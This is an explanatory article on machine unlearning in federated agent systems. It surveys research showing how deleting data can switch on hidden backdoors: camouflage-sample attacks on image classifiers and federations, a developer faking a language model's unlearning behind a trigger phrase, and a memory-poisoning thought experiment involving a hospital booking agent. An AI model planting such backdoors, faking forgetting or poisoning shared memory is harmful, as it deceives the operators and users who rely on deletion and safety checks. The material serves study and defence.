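# Unlearning in federated agent systems: how deleting data or memories could activate hidden attacks

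## What is a federated agent system, and what does deleting something from it involve?

A federated agent system is a group of AI agents that work in separate private environments and improve one another by exchanging model updates, memories, skills or other knowledge. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by planning, calling software tools, reading the results and trying again. The raw records the agents learn from stay with their owners, such as banks or hospitals. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

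A patient may withdraw consent and ask for their data to be deleted, or a company may leave a consortium and want its contribution removed. The familiar worry is that the removal doesn't work. A less familiar one is that it works but makes the system dangerous, because the deleted data had been suppressing harmful behavior.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning means training one shared model from many participants' updates while their raw data stay with them. A server sends the current model to the participants, usually called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and uploads only the change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. The server averages the changes, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round from there. In the most common version, federated averaging, clients with more data count for more:

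$$\theta^{+} = \theta + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the old weights, $\Delta_k$ is the change that client $k$ uploads, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total across clients.

Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records train a shared model. The first hospital's training raises one of the model's weights by 2, the second's lowers it by 1, and the third's raises it by 0.5. The average, weighted by number of records, is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.3, so the shared weight rises by 0.2. If the first hospital leaves a year later, the server can't simply subtract that hospital's contribution of 0.2. In the next round, all three hospitals trained from a model that already contained it, so their later updates partly depend on it. This is the basic reason deletion from a trained model is hard, even without agents.

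Even when the training data stays local, attackers can sometimes reconstruct training text from an uploaded weight update.

### Why agents share more than weights

Much of what an agent learns while working is stored as text in notes, procedures and tool instructions, rather than in the model's weights. Often there are also no common weights to average. *Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) considers organisations whose frozen models differ from one another's. These organisations can't exchange model updates, and exchanging raw interaction logs would leak private data. Exchanging plain text is also difficult, because the software that merges it can't distinguish a usage statistic from a rule that must be preserved.

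*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general description of the setting so far. It divides each client's agent into five components: a policy, which chooses actions and consists of model weights or prompts; a memory, which stores experience for later retrieval; tools, each with a description of what it does for the agent to read; an evaluator, which judges how well a task went; and structured knowledge, which includes business rules and skills.

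A round follows the same steps as before, but clients can upload more kinds of content. In the local update, each client turns its private experience into an upload with one slot per component, and any slot may be empty. A coordinator aggregates the uploads, and each client then adapts the result to its own agent. If only the policy slot is filled, and it holds a change in weights, the scheme reduces to ordinary federated averaging.

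Aggregation also works differently. A server can average numbers but not paragraphs of advice, so a language model has to read the contributions, drop duplicates and write a merged version. This makes the coordinator an agent too. Yang and colleagues use banks that verify customers' identities as their running example. One bank notices that applications fail when a document and the official registry transliterate a name differently, and shares the lesson "normalize the transliteration first" without sharing any application.

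The framework sets three objectives: the agents should do their tasks well, uploads should leak little private data, and communication overhead should be low. Yang and colleagues discuss poisoning briefly. They point out that a shared tool description acts as an instruction to every agent that reads it, so aggregation must resist malicious contributions, and they list protection against such contributions as an open research question. They don't discuss deletion at all, and their formula for shared memory only adds items: a client's new memory is the union of its old memory and the retrieved shared items.

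Still, two of the paper's mathematical definitions are useful for thinking about deletion. To measure how much client $j$ helps client $k$, the paper defines the agent that $k$ would have obtained had $j$'s updates been withheld. A complete deletion of client $j$ should produce exactly this agent, although the paper uses it only to assign credit. The other definition is a privacy measure, one form of which is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change what a client uploads. If the limit were strong, a later deletion would have little to undo on the shared side. But none of the surveyed methods that exchange text or rules has a formal privacy mechanism.

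### What the agents actually send

*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares skills among clients. A skill is a folder with a written procedure and sometimes a few scripts. After a task, the client's language model turns what happened into a patch containing new or edited files, a list of files it proposes to delete, the task's reward and a one-sentence summary. The client sends only this patch to the server, where an agent reads every client's patches and writes a separate skill library for each client.

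One rule from the experiments shows how knowledge passes between clients. A client running the Qwen model made a double-counting error in a capacity-planning task and wrote a rule to prevent it, but the rule covered only one particular week. Two rounds later, the client rewrote the rule to cover any starting period. In round 6, a client running a different model, Kimi, used the inherited rule to solve a task that a Kimi agent that had learned alone failed. Sharing can also cause harm without an attacker. A table of field names written by a third client reached the Kimi client's library and led it to use the wrong names on a later task. The verifier rejected the output.

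With three identical clients, sharing raised average task success from 37.4% to 45.8%. With mixed models, the average gains were around 5 or 6 points. The paper's headline figure of 44.4 points is the best result for one model on one family of tasks. In the privacy audit, which matters more here, 5.08% of the 1,123 sensitive details in the sampled task logs survived into outgoing patches, compared with 52% for a naive summary. The updates that the server sent back contained only 0.09% of the details, but the libraries at the end of a round contained 3.12%. The details that got through were in plain text.

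FederatedSkill has a delete operation that removes a file from a library. This is not unlearning, because it doesn't remove anything other clients' libraries have absorbed from that file.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, which is designed for organisations or platforms where each user has a personal agent. Each user's preferences stay with that user, while reusable experience is shared in two stages. A language model first edits the user's local collection, and the accepted edits then serve as evidence for editing a shared pool. On recorded web-navigation tasks, this raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 points compared with agents that had only their own experience. The benefit disappeared when users already had relevant experience.

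In the second stage, a local replacement or removal need not lead to the same operation in the shared pool, according to Hu and colleagues. This is sensible, since one user's change of mind shouldn't erase what others rely on, but it also means that a deletion can remove an entry locally while leaving its content in the shared pool. Merging also makes deletion harder. In one of their coding tests, the shared pool ended with 40 entries, compared with 462 in a version that only appended entries. A single entry in the smaller pool presumably combines the experience of many users, and no one of them can withdraw their contribution cleanly.

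Other designs make removal even harder. In *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), clients propose edits to one shared skill document, and they can append, insert or replace text, but there is no delete operation. The server publishes a new version only if the clients' own validation scores don't fall. This guards well against bad edits, but it would presumably also block a deletion that made the skill slightly worse at its job. *FedWorld* (Hou, 2026) has agents exchange abstract rules about what their actions cause, and warns that a rule that holds for most clients may be wrong for a minority.

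The federated part of the problem mostly concerns systems that people are still building. Yang and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 29 September 2026 for their survey of federated agent methods, call federated fine-tuning of model weights established. But in their list of methods for agents, all six that share memory, tool knowledge, rules or skills are preprints. FederatedSkill ran with three clients and assumed that everyone in the federation was trustworthy. ShareMem's web test divided public benchmark tasks among 20 simulated users. Agents with long-term memory are much further along. They store records outside the model's weights and retrieve them in later sessions. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) describes such memory as a standard component, so the single-agent part of the problem already exists.

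### Forgetting, exactly or roughly

A deletion request divides the data into a forget set, which is the data to remove, and a retain set, which is everything whose influence should stay. In a federated network, the forget set can be selected task records, a whole client's data, or all records of one task across every client (*When Unlearning Fails*, 2026).

Exact unlearning retrains the model from the start without the forget set. The result is correct by construction because the new model never saw the data. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and in a federation every remaining client has to come back and repeat its part. Approximate unlearning edits the existing model to imitate a retrained one, for instance by training it further so that it stops giving the answers it learned from the forget set. This takes far less computation, but it's uncertain how closely the edited model matches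 a retrained one.

Agents make unlearning harder to test as well as harder to carry out. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes an agent that can answer a question from its weights, an external memory store or a web search. Its definition of agent unlearning therefore covers the agent's whole course of action, including memory retrievals and tool calls. Under this definition, the ease of recovering the target knowledge must not exceed a threshold $\epsilon_f$, even in the worst case considered, and the agent must lose no more than $\epsilon_r$ of its usefulness on other questions. In the paper's example, three approximate methods removed a fact from the weights, but the model then made up a replacement when it should have declined to answer.

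In security, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in an image. An attacker can plant one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the desired output. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

### One patient's record

In an invented example, a hospital uses an agent to book procedures and shares what the agent learns with other hospitals. Staff have to send a patient home before a minor operation because nobody had asked whether she takes blood thinners. The agent stores the conversation, and that night it summarizes the week's cancellations, including hers. The summary contributes to a line in the hospital's booking skill, "ask about blood thinners a week ahead". A patch carries that line to the coordinator, who merges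 it with similar advice from other hospitals. Some months later, the hospitals fine-tune a shared model on their agents' task logs, including the log of her case.

Then she asks the hospital to delete her record.

| Where the record went | What is there now | What removal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Raw memory | The conversation, its search index entry, backups | The hospital deletes all copies |
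| Summary | A few words on her case among others | The hospital rewrites the summary without her |
| Shared skill | One line, merged with other hospitals' advice | The coordinator and every recipient trace the line and decide whether it stands |
| Shared weights | A tiny shift, mixed into later training | The federation retrains, or approximates the result |

The summary is an example of a derived record, which is a summary, reflection, embedding or graph entry made from an earlier memory. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that software can search for the text. Deleting the conversation leaves its derived records in place unless someone kept track of which records came from it.

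It is harder to decide whether the shared line must be deleted, because it doesn't mention her. The standard behind exact unlearning suggests that it can stay only if it would exist had the agent never met her. Yang and colleagues propose a rule that makes this test concrete, under which a lesson leaves a client only if enough separate pieces of evidence support it. Suppose the threshold is five cases. If the hospital had twenty such cancellations, it would have shared the line without her, and the line can stay. If it had exactly five, it would not have shared the line without her, so strictly speaking the advice should be deleted from the hospital's patch and from any library that has it solely because of this hospital. The definition implies this outcome, but almost nobody would want it, since the advice is good and protects other patients. This is an early sign that complete deletion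 can conflict with keeping a system safe.

No method yet guarantees deletion across everything in the table. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) reviews the attempts and concludes that formal deletion guarantees across an agent's linked summaries, indices, skills, backups and weights remain an open problem. One of the methods it reviews cleans memory and weights together. It removes records that depend only on the deleted data, and marks records with several sources as invalid without erasing them, which is called soft revocation.

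### Two ways for a deletion to go wrong

A deletion can fail by leaving some influence behind. This residue can collect in any of the places listed in the table. *OBLIVION* (2026) tests whether a deployed agent can rebuild a skill that an operator has revoked, using helper scripts, memory entries, registry records and old task traces. *When Unlearning Fails* describes forgotten influence that regenerates while a network keeps operating, so one successful deletion isn't enough. If the deletion was meant to remove poison, residue means that the poison still has an effect.

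Even a complete deletion can do harm if it removes something that was suppressing harmful behaviour. This is known as activation by deletion. In a trained model, the suppressor can be a set of camouflage samples, which are training examples that cancel a backdoor's effect for as long as they remain in the data. In an agent's memory, it might be a correction. Suppose an attacker had planted a false note in the booking agent's store (an attack known as memory poisoning), saying that the surgical clinic no longer needs to hear about blood thinners. The note had no effect because the agent always retrieved it together with a nurse's remark that it was wrong, which the nurse had made in our patient's conversation. When the hospital fully carries out the patient's deletion request, it removes the remark, and the agent then retrieves only the false note.

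That story is a thought experiment, but its logic doesn't depend on anyone being careless. Residue is a difference between the system after deletion and an ideal system that never had the forget set. In a pure case of activation, the two systems match, and both are harmful. Better unlearning removes residue by bringing the system closer to the ideal one, but it doesn't prevent activation. Exact unlearning may trigger activation most reliably, because it removes the suppressor most thoroughly.

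The usual checks can also miss a backdoor that deletion activates. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* requires that nobody can recover the target knowledge and that the agent stays useful on other questions. A deletion that activates a backdoor can meet both conditions, because the deleted data are gone and the agent behaves normally unless somebody sends it the trigger.

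## How can removing training data switch on a backdoor in a model?

Researchers have tested backdoor activation by deletion most thoroughly in image classifiers that one company trains centrally. The attacker adds two kinds of images containing the trigger to the training data. Poison samples have the label that the attacker wants the model to give, while camouflage samples have their correct labels. While both kinds remain in the data, their labels conflict, so the trigger has little effect on the model. The attacker then asks the company to delete the camouflage samples, which leaves only the poison samples to determine how the model responds to the trigger.

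### From contribution to activation

*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes a version in which the attacker needs no access to the model while preparing the attack. In its scenario, a company trains a classifier on pictures from its users, checks the model for backdoors, puts it into service and deletes users' pictures on request. Any user could be the attacker.

One of their test datasets is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify any picture with a small checkerboard in the corner as an airplane. The attacker adds two kinds of pictures to the training set, alongside everyone else's. The first kind shows cats and trucks with the checkerboard, labeled "airplane". The second kind has the same checkerboard and a little random noise over the picture, but is labeled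 correctly.

The company then inspects the trained model. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures looks normal, so the company might also run a backdoor detector. Alam and colleagues tested three published detectors. STRIP lays other pictures over an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that moves every picture into the same class. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations in the model's internal activity. With one camouflage sample per poison sample, all three flagged the CIFAR-10 model with the checkerboard trigger. With five, all three missed the backdoor, because they look for signs of a working trigger and the trigger is still mostly inactive at this stage.

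Once the model is in service, the attacker asks the company to delete the camouflage samples. The pictures did come from this user, and the company did train on them, so an ownership check would find nothing wrong. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) distinguish people who contribute data, people who request deletions and people who use the finished model, and note that an attacker who combines these roles is generally stronger. The camouflage attack needs all three roles, but an ordinary account may well provide them on a service built from its users' own data.

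When the company has carried out the deletion, the attacker submits a picture with the checkerboard, and the model classifies it as an airplane.

### A counting example

Suppose the training data contain 20 trigger examples with the attacker's label and 80 with correct labels. A very simple model might estimate the probability of the attacker's label by counting:

$$\hat{P}(\text{attacker's label} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{20}{20+80} = 0.20$$

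After the company deletes the 80 camouflage samples, the same estimate becomes 20/20, or 1.00, even though the attacker has added no new data.

A classifier outputs the label with the highest estimated probability, so the deletion would switch this toy model from never giving the attacker's label to always giving it. After 40 deletions, the estimate is 20/60, or 0.33, and the model still answers correctly. The estimate reaches 0.50 after 60 deletions, and the sixty-first changes the output to the attacker's label. Someone who tested the model after each of the first 59 deletions would find nothing wrong.

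Real networks don't count like this, because they respond to the whole picture as well as the trigger, but the example is roughly right about the effect of the ratio. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of poison and camouflage samples, Alam and colleagues measured attack success rates between 52% and 63%, depending on the trigger, compared with 50% from counting. With five camouflage samples per poison sample, they measured between 17% and 19%, compared with 17% from counting. The match is partly luck, since the same five-to-one ratio brought the average attack success rate down to 6.62% on GTSRB, a dataset of road signs.

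### Why retraining from scratch doesn't help

The company trained on $D \cup P \cup C$, where $D$ is the clean pictures, $P$ is the poison and $C$ is the camouflage. The deletion request covers $C$, so exact unlearning trains a new model on $D \cup P$. This is the training set of an ordinary backdoor attack, so the new model has the backdoor. The company has made no mistake, since the backdoor would have worked from the first day without the camouflage.

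Measurements support this argument. Alam and colleagues used exact retraining to delete the camouflage and averaged their results over four kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.06% with poison alone, 17.89% with camouflage added and 99.31% after the deletion. Deletion also raised the rate from 6.62% to 96.48% on GTSRB, from 9.24% to 93.75% on CIFAR-100 and from 11.57% to 95.23% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary pictures after deletion was, on average, within about 1.4 points of its level with poison alone, so an accuracy test would have given the company little warning.

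Alam and colleagues didn't test approximate unlearning, but they expect the attack to work there too, because approximate methods are designed to imitate the retrained model. This is reasonable, although a poor imitation might switch the backdoor on only partly, as happened in some later experiments.

### How the attack developed

Pairing poison with camouflage goes back to *Hidden Poison*, which Di and colleagues released in 2022. Its attacker needed full access to the target model to prepare the samples, according to Alam and colleagues, and few companies would give an outsider such access.

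Later attacks still used a deletion request to switch on the backdoor, but required the attacker to know less. In BAMU, the attacker doesn't need to see the model's weights. UBA-Inf, which Huang, Mao and Zhong published in 2024, chooses its camouflage with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changes a model's outputs. The attacker computes these on a substitute model, which takes extra data to train. ReVeil needs neither a substitute model nor extra data. BadFU applies camouflage to federated learning.

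In these attacks, the deletion requests contain doctored pictures, which a careful company might spot. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that avoids this problem by requesting the deletion of only unaltered pictures. The attacker first adds a nearly invisible trigger to some pictures of the target class and some of other classes, all with correct labels. If the target class is "airplane", some airplane pictures and some cat pictures now contain the trigger, and the cat pictures keep the model from linking it firmly to airplanes. The attacker then asks the company to delete clean cat pictures. According to Arazzi and colleagues, unlearning these weakens the link between the trigger and "cat" but leaves the link between the trigger and "airplane" in place.

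The experiments used MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with five approximate unlearning methods. The attack succeeded between 26.5% and 28.3% of the time before deletion and between 47.6% and 94.2% afterwards, depending on the dataset and method. The choice of which pictures to alter was essential, because when the attacker chose them at random, the backdoor already worked at least 86% of the time before any deletion.

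These results need some caution because the models were not very accurate to begin with, at 70.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on STL-10. The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, since the main results give 28.3% and a later comparison, apparently of the same setup, gives 39.1%.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that Arazzi and colleagues' attacker asks for the deletion of records it never submitted. A company that checked requests against submissions would reject them. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' own attack, from July 2026, every sample has its correct label and the attacker deletes only samples it contributed. The attacker first trains two networks, one to produce triggers and one to produce camouflage, and simulates both the training and the deletion on a stand-in model. The camouflage network learns to make images whose effect on training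 opposes the trigger's effect.

This takes much more work than ReVeil and again requires a stand-in model and suitable data. But the attacker avoids ReVeil's obvious weakness, that anybody who looks at the poison samples will see cats labeled "airplane".

Zhao and colleagues also reran some of the earlier attacks. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. "Gradient ascent" adjusts the model's weights to make it perform worse on the samples it should forget. "Sharded retraining" is an exact method that splits the data into parts, trains a model on each part and retrains only the models whose data a deletion affects.

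| Attack | Who ran it | Unlearning method | Success before deletion | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeil | Alam and colleagues | Exact retraining | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| UBA-Inf | Zhao and colleagues | Sharded retraining | 14.69% | 89.32% |
| UBA-Inf | Zhao and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 17.36% | 54.09% |
| Clean unlearning attack | Arazzi and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 28.3% | 78.6% |
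| Clean unlearning attack | Zhao and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 22.84% | 41.65% |
| Clean-label attack | Zhao and colleagues | Sharded retraining | 8.91% | 89.01% |
| Clean-label attack | Zhao and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 12.67% | 87.87% |

UBA-Inf is much stronger under exact retraining than under gradient ascent, as expected if approximate deletion removes only part of what suppresses the backdoor. The clean unlearning attack did far worse when Zhao and colleagues reran it than in the original experiments by Arazzi and colleagues. The reruns probably understate the older attacks, because Zhao and colleagues adapted them to their own rules and had little reason to tune them. But their models were also more accurate than those of Arazzi and colleagues, and a poorly trained model may be easier to manipulate.

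The clean-label attack also worked on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs. Unlearning raised its success rate from 10–15% to 80–83% with all three unlearning methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. The attack still worked when the stand-in model had a different architecture from the real one.

### Is it the camouflage, or would any deletion do it?

Approximate unlearning disturbs a model no matter which data it removes, and this might make the model more vulnerable to a trigger. Zhao and colleagues ran control tests for this effect on CIFAR-10, using gradient ascent to remove the same number of samples each time.

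| What the model trained on | What unlearning removed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | Random clean pictures | 3.93% | 7.29% |
| Clean pictures and poison | Random clean pictures | 60.72% | 83.64% |
| Clean pictures, poison and camouflage | Clean originals of the camouflage pictures | 12.67% | 36.78% |
| Clean pictures, poison and camouflage | Camouflage samples | 12.67% | 87.87% |

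Removing the camouflage raised the attack success rate by 75 points. Applying the same update to the clean originals, which the model had never trained on in that form, raised it by 24 points. So about 51 points of the increase depend on the camouflage itself, leaving roughly a third that doesn't. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the tests left out an obvious comparison, which is removing random clean pictures from the model that had both poison and camouflage.

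The poison-only model's backdoor grew stronger by 23 points when the experimenters removed random clean pictures, which nobody had designed to suppress it. At least with this unlearning method, an innocent deletion can apparently strengthen an existing backdoor.

Removing the camouflage also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.35% to 83.24%, which a company would surely notice. But removing random pictures from a clean model cut accuracy too, from 93.68% to 86.29%, so the company couldn't tell from the drop that it had just carried out an attack.

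The size of the effect in these results is hard to explain with the counting estimate. Camouflage made up 3% of the training data, which would be 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and the deletion covered only 250 of them. With 500 poison samples, this would raise the estimate only from 0.25 to 0.29. Gradient ascent might explain the much larger effect, because it withdraws a sample's influence and also pushes the model to get that sample wrong. The model may generalise this error to other pictures with the trigger.

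Exact retraining involves no such push, yet the attack reached 89.01% with sharded retraining, compared with 60.72% for a model trained without any camouflage. The two models were trained differently, which could explain some of the gap, but retraining without a sixth of the camouflage shouldn't make the attack stronger than training with no camouflage would. ReVeil is therefore more reliable evidence about exact unlearning.

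All the success rates so far come from small image classifiers. ResNet-18, the most common model in these experiments, has about 11 million weights, and the classifiers choose from at most a few hundred labels. Language models have billions of weights and can produce any text. Three studies of unlearning in language models examine related threats, but none tests a backdoor hidden by camouflage samples that are later deleted.

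### When the party doing the unlearning plants the backdoor

*Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer who publishes a language model can fake the removal of a copyrighted book from it. During unlearning, the developer trains the model to forget the book when asked an ordinary question but to keep giving the original answers when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

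One test of this used MUSE-Books, a benchmark for forgetting books, and a model with 7 billion weights. One of the benchmark's scores measures how closely the model reproduces passages word for word, on a scale up to 100. The original model scored 99.70, and unlearning without a backdoor brought this down to 0.00. The backdoored version scored 0.02 without the trigger and 90.71 with it, so anyone who ran the standard test would conclude that the model had forgotten the books. The effect was weaker on a benchmark of hazardous biology questions, where the original model answered 67.14% correctly and a backdoored version answered 31.58% correctly without the trigger and 58.13% with it.

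The trigger works best at the very start of the prompt. Language models tend to give the first few tokens (pieces of words) a lot of attention even when these carry no meaning, which researchers call an attention sink. When Shang and colleagues blocked attention to the first eight positions, word-for-word recall with the trigger fell from 90.71 to 0.14. But the model's score on questions about the book fell only from 55.52 to 40.77 with the trigger, and without the trigger it rose from 24.42 to 32.85, so the model had forgotten less.

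In this case, the knowledge was deliberately left in the model as a form of residue, so no deletion activates anything. The attacker has to control the whole unlearning process, so an ordinary user who can only send deletion requests couldn't carry out the attack.

### When a requester chooses what the model forgets

*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who uses unlearning requests to target reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The attacker wants the model to answer certain inputs incorrectly and to write reasoning that supports the wrong answer, because reasoning that contradicted the answer would reveal the manipulation.

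The attacker works out which training records make the model less likely to give the wrong answers the attacker wants, then asks for their deletion. This attack uses no trigger and doesn't require the attacker to have planted anything during training. In a stronger version, the attacker adds a short string of text to the records in the request, assuming that the company can't compare them with the data it trained on.

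In the experiments, the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each test had 20 target reviews. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's answer was wrong and another language model judged its reasoning coherent. When deletion requests contained doctored records and covered 5% of the data, attempts succeeded three times as often as in a control that added random text to the same records. Requests made up of genuine records succeeded less often, but still more often than random selections of the same size.

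The attackers also tested preparing the request on one model and using it on another. The paper reports values of 0.85 and 0.94 for two pairs of models, but these are relative to the highest success rate in the comparison, not absolute rates.

The result on ordinary language models is easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues chose records whose deletion would damage a Mistral model's answers on selected targets. With one unlearning method, deleting these records removed nearly all of the model's ability to answer them correctly, while deleting random records removed about 38%. So it matters a lot who chooses the records to delete, even when the model has no backdoor. But the test used only 20 targets, and the strongest version of the attack assumes that the attacker knows both the model and its training data.

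### When legitimate requests harm something nobody asked to remove

A deletion request can also do damage when every record in it is genuine and the requester is entitled to make it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that language models store facts about different things in overlapping parts of their internal representations. When unlearning changes the representation of one entity, such as a person, a brand or a disease, it also shifts others that overlap with it, even if the entities are unrelated in meaning.

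An attacker who wants a model to lose a medical concept could therefore request the removal of harmless entities that overlap with it, without mentioning the concept itself. Li and colleagues call this the proxy unlearning attack. The company carries out the request and confirms that the entities are gone.

The experiments tested a Llama model and a Qwen model on general facts, biomedical terms and knowledge about demographic groups. A separate language model scored answers about each entity from 0 to 1. Averaged over all settings, the target score fell by 0.331 and the score for unrelated entities by 0.082. Random requests of the same size lowered the target score by only 0.052. In the worst case, with demographic groups and the Llama model, the target score fell from 0.850 to 0.281.

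The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals either. Li and colleagues also searched for overlaps in a smaller model from the same family, and requests based on that search still lowered target scores by 0.090 to 0.168.

The same damage could happen by accident, when someone asks to remove an entity that happens to overlap with an important one, but the paper's random requests suggest that such accidents would usually be mild.

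The proposed defence checks for overlaps with a list of protected entities before the deletion and repairs any damage afterwards. In one test with the Llama model and general facts, the repair raised the target score from 0.498 to 0.800, close to the original 0.842. But it also undid part of the deletion, raising the score of the entities the model was supposed to forget from 0.377 to 0.590.

The results all come from two approximate unlearning methods, and it isn't clear that the threat would remain after exact unlearning. A model retrained without the harmless entities would still learn the medical concept from the data about that concept. If this is right, better unlearning would largely remove the proxy threat, but not the camouflage attack.

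## Does the attack still work when training is spread over many participants?

The attack worked in the only kind of federation where researchers have tried it, which had five participants including the attacker. In most tests with full retraining, a request to delete the camouflage samples raised the attack success rate from below 30% to above 90%. Apparently, no one has yet replicated the result independently or tested the attack with many more participants.

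### What federation changes

Because the training pictures stay with the clients, only the attacker can check the attacker's pictures for wrong labels. The server also can't confirm that a client stopped training on the samples it asked to delete, because each client does its own training.

Averaging seems to favour the defender, since the attacker's update is only one of several. But the protection depends on how long the clients train between averages. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to reduce its errors, and the server averages the gradients:

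$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g_k$ is the average gradient over client $k$'s $n_k$ examples. Multiplying $g_k$ by $n_k$ gives the sum of the gradients over that client's examples, so the expression averages over all clients' examples. A company with all the pictures in one place would take the same step. If 850 of 50,000 pictures are poison, they have the same influence on the step either way, so this kind of averaging adds no protection.

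In federated averaging, each client trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the server averages the copies. The attacker's copy may learn the trigger well and then lose much of it when the server averages it with four copies trained without the trigger. But the honest clients have no pictures that contradict the trigger, so the attacker can strengthen it again in the next round.

Deletion has to undo contributions from many rounds, so in the exact method every client retrains, and the requesting client leaves out the samples it named. FedEraser, a well-known approximate method, avoids most of this work. Clients save their updates at intervals during training. When a deletion request arrives, they do some new training every few rounds and use it to correct the saved updates, so that the model develops roughly as it would have without the deleted contribution.

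FedEraser is designed to remove a whole client, and most research on federated unlearning has the same focus, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025). If the server removed the attacker entirely, it would remove the poison along with the camouflage, and the attack would fail. The attack therefore needs a federation that deletes individual samples but keeps the client that requested the deletion. A hospital that has to delete one patient's records also needs this kind of deletion, and newer methods such as *FedCARE* (2026) support it.

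### One dishonest hospital out of five

*Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the BadFU attack on federations of a few institutions, such as hospitals training a shared diagnostic model. In the paper's example, a dishonest hospital wants the model to classify its own X-rays as low-risk whenever they contain a subtle pattern, perhaps to avoid scrutiny from insurance auditors.

The attacker controls one client and knows nothing about the other clients' data. It holds a majority of the examples with the target label, plus a small set of examples covering every label. The clients' data differ, as they would if one hospital specialised in certain diseases. The server follows the protocol, and so does the attacker, apart from what it puts in its own training data. It doesn't enlarge its updates to dominate the average, as many earlier federated backdoor attacks did, and it only asks to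 delete samples that it trained on.

Since the attacker does its own training, it wouldn't strictly need the deletion request while training is going on. It could stop using the camouflage without the server knowing. The request becomes useful after training has ended and the server has checked the model, because it makes the federation update the model again.

Lu and colleagues use two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly. For the attack success rate, they take only test pictures from outside the target class, add the trigger to them and compute

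$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered pictures classified as the target class}}{\text{all triggered pictures}}$$

The datasets were CIFAR-10, the similar but 100-class CIFAR-100, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The trigger was either a small patch in the corner or a faint watermark over the whole picture. The attacker added it to 1,000 MNIST pictures and 850 pictures from each CIFAR dataset, about 1.7% of each dataset's training data. If the five clients held equal amounts of data, this would be about 8.5% of the attacker's own CIFAR pictures.

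The table shows attack success rates with federated averaging when each client held most of the pictures from a few classes.

| Dataset and trigger | Model | Before the request | After full retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | Two-layer network | 24.08% | 96.95% | 90.36% |
| MNIST, patch | LeNet-5 | 19.87% | 91.96% | 68.55% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | ResNet-18 | 21.55% | 99.32% | 90.76% |
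| CIFAR-10, patch | VGG-16 | 11.33% | 91.02% | 49.23% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | ResNet-18 | 15.85% | 70.30% | 53.72% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | VGG-16 | 15.99% | 80.14% | 53.34% |

Full retraining activated the backdoor more strongly than FedEraser did in every row. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points in all these tests, compared with about 10 points when Zhao and colleagues removed the camouflage by gradient ascent in their centralized experiments. The smaller drop would give a federation less reason to suspect an attack.

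However, the backdoor wasn't completely hidden before the request. If a clean model with 85% accuracy spread its errors evenly, it would put only about 2% of these pictures in the target class. A rate around 20% is much higher, but someone would have to know the trigger to measure it.

Lu and colleagues also tried two other approximate unlearning methods. In FedU, the requesting client estimates how its deleted samples influenced the model and subtracts that influence from its own update. Unlearning with FedU raised the attack's success rate on MNIST from 24.11% to 60.12%. In SIFU, the server returns to an earlier version of the model that depended less on the requesting client, adds noise and resumes training. Unlearning with SIFU raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.69% to 85.59%.

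### Which details matter

The attack doesn't seem to depend on one particular way of dividing the data. In a second set of tests, a random procedure gave each client an uneven mix of classes. The patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.65% before the request and 98.15% after retraining. The watermark also worked better than in the first set, reaching 92.22%.

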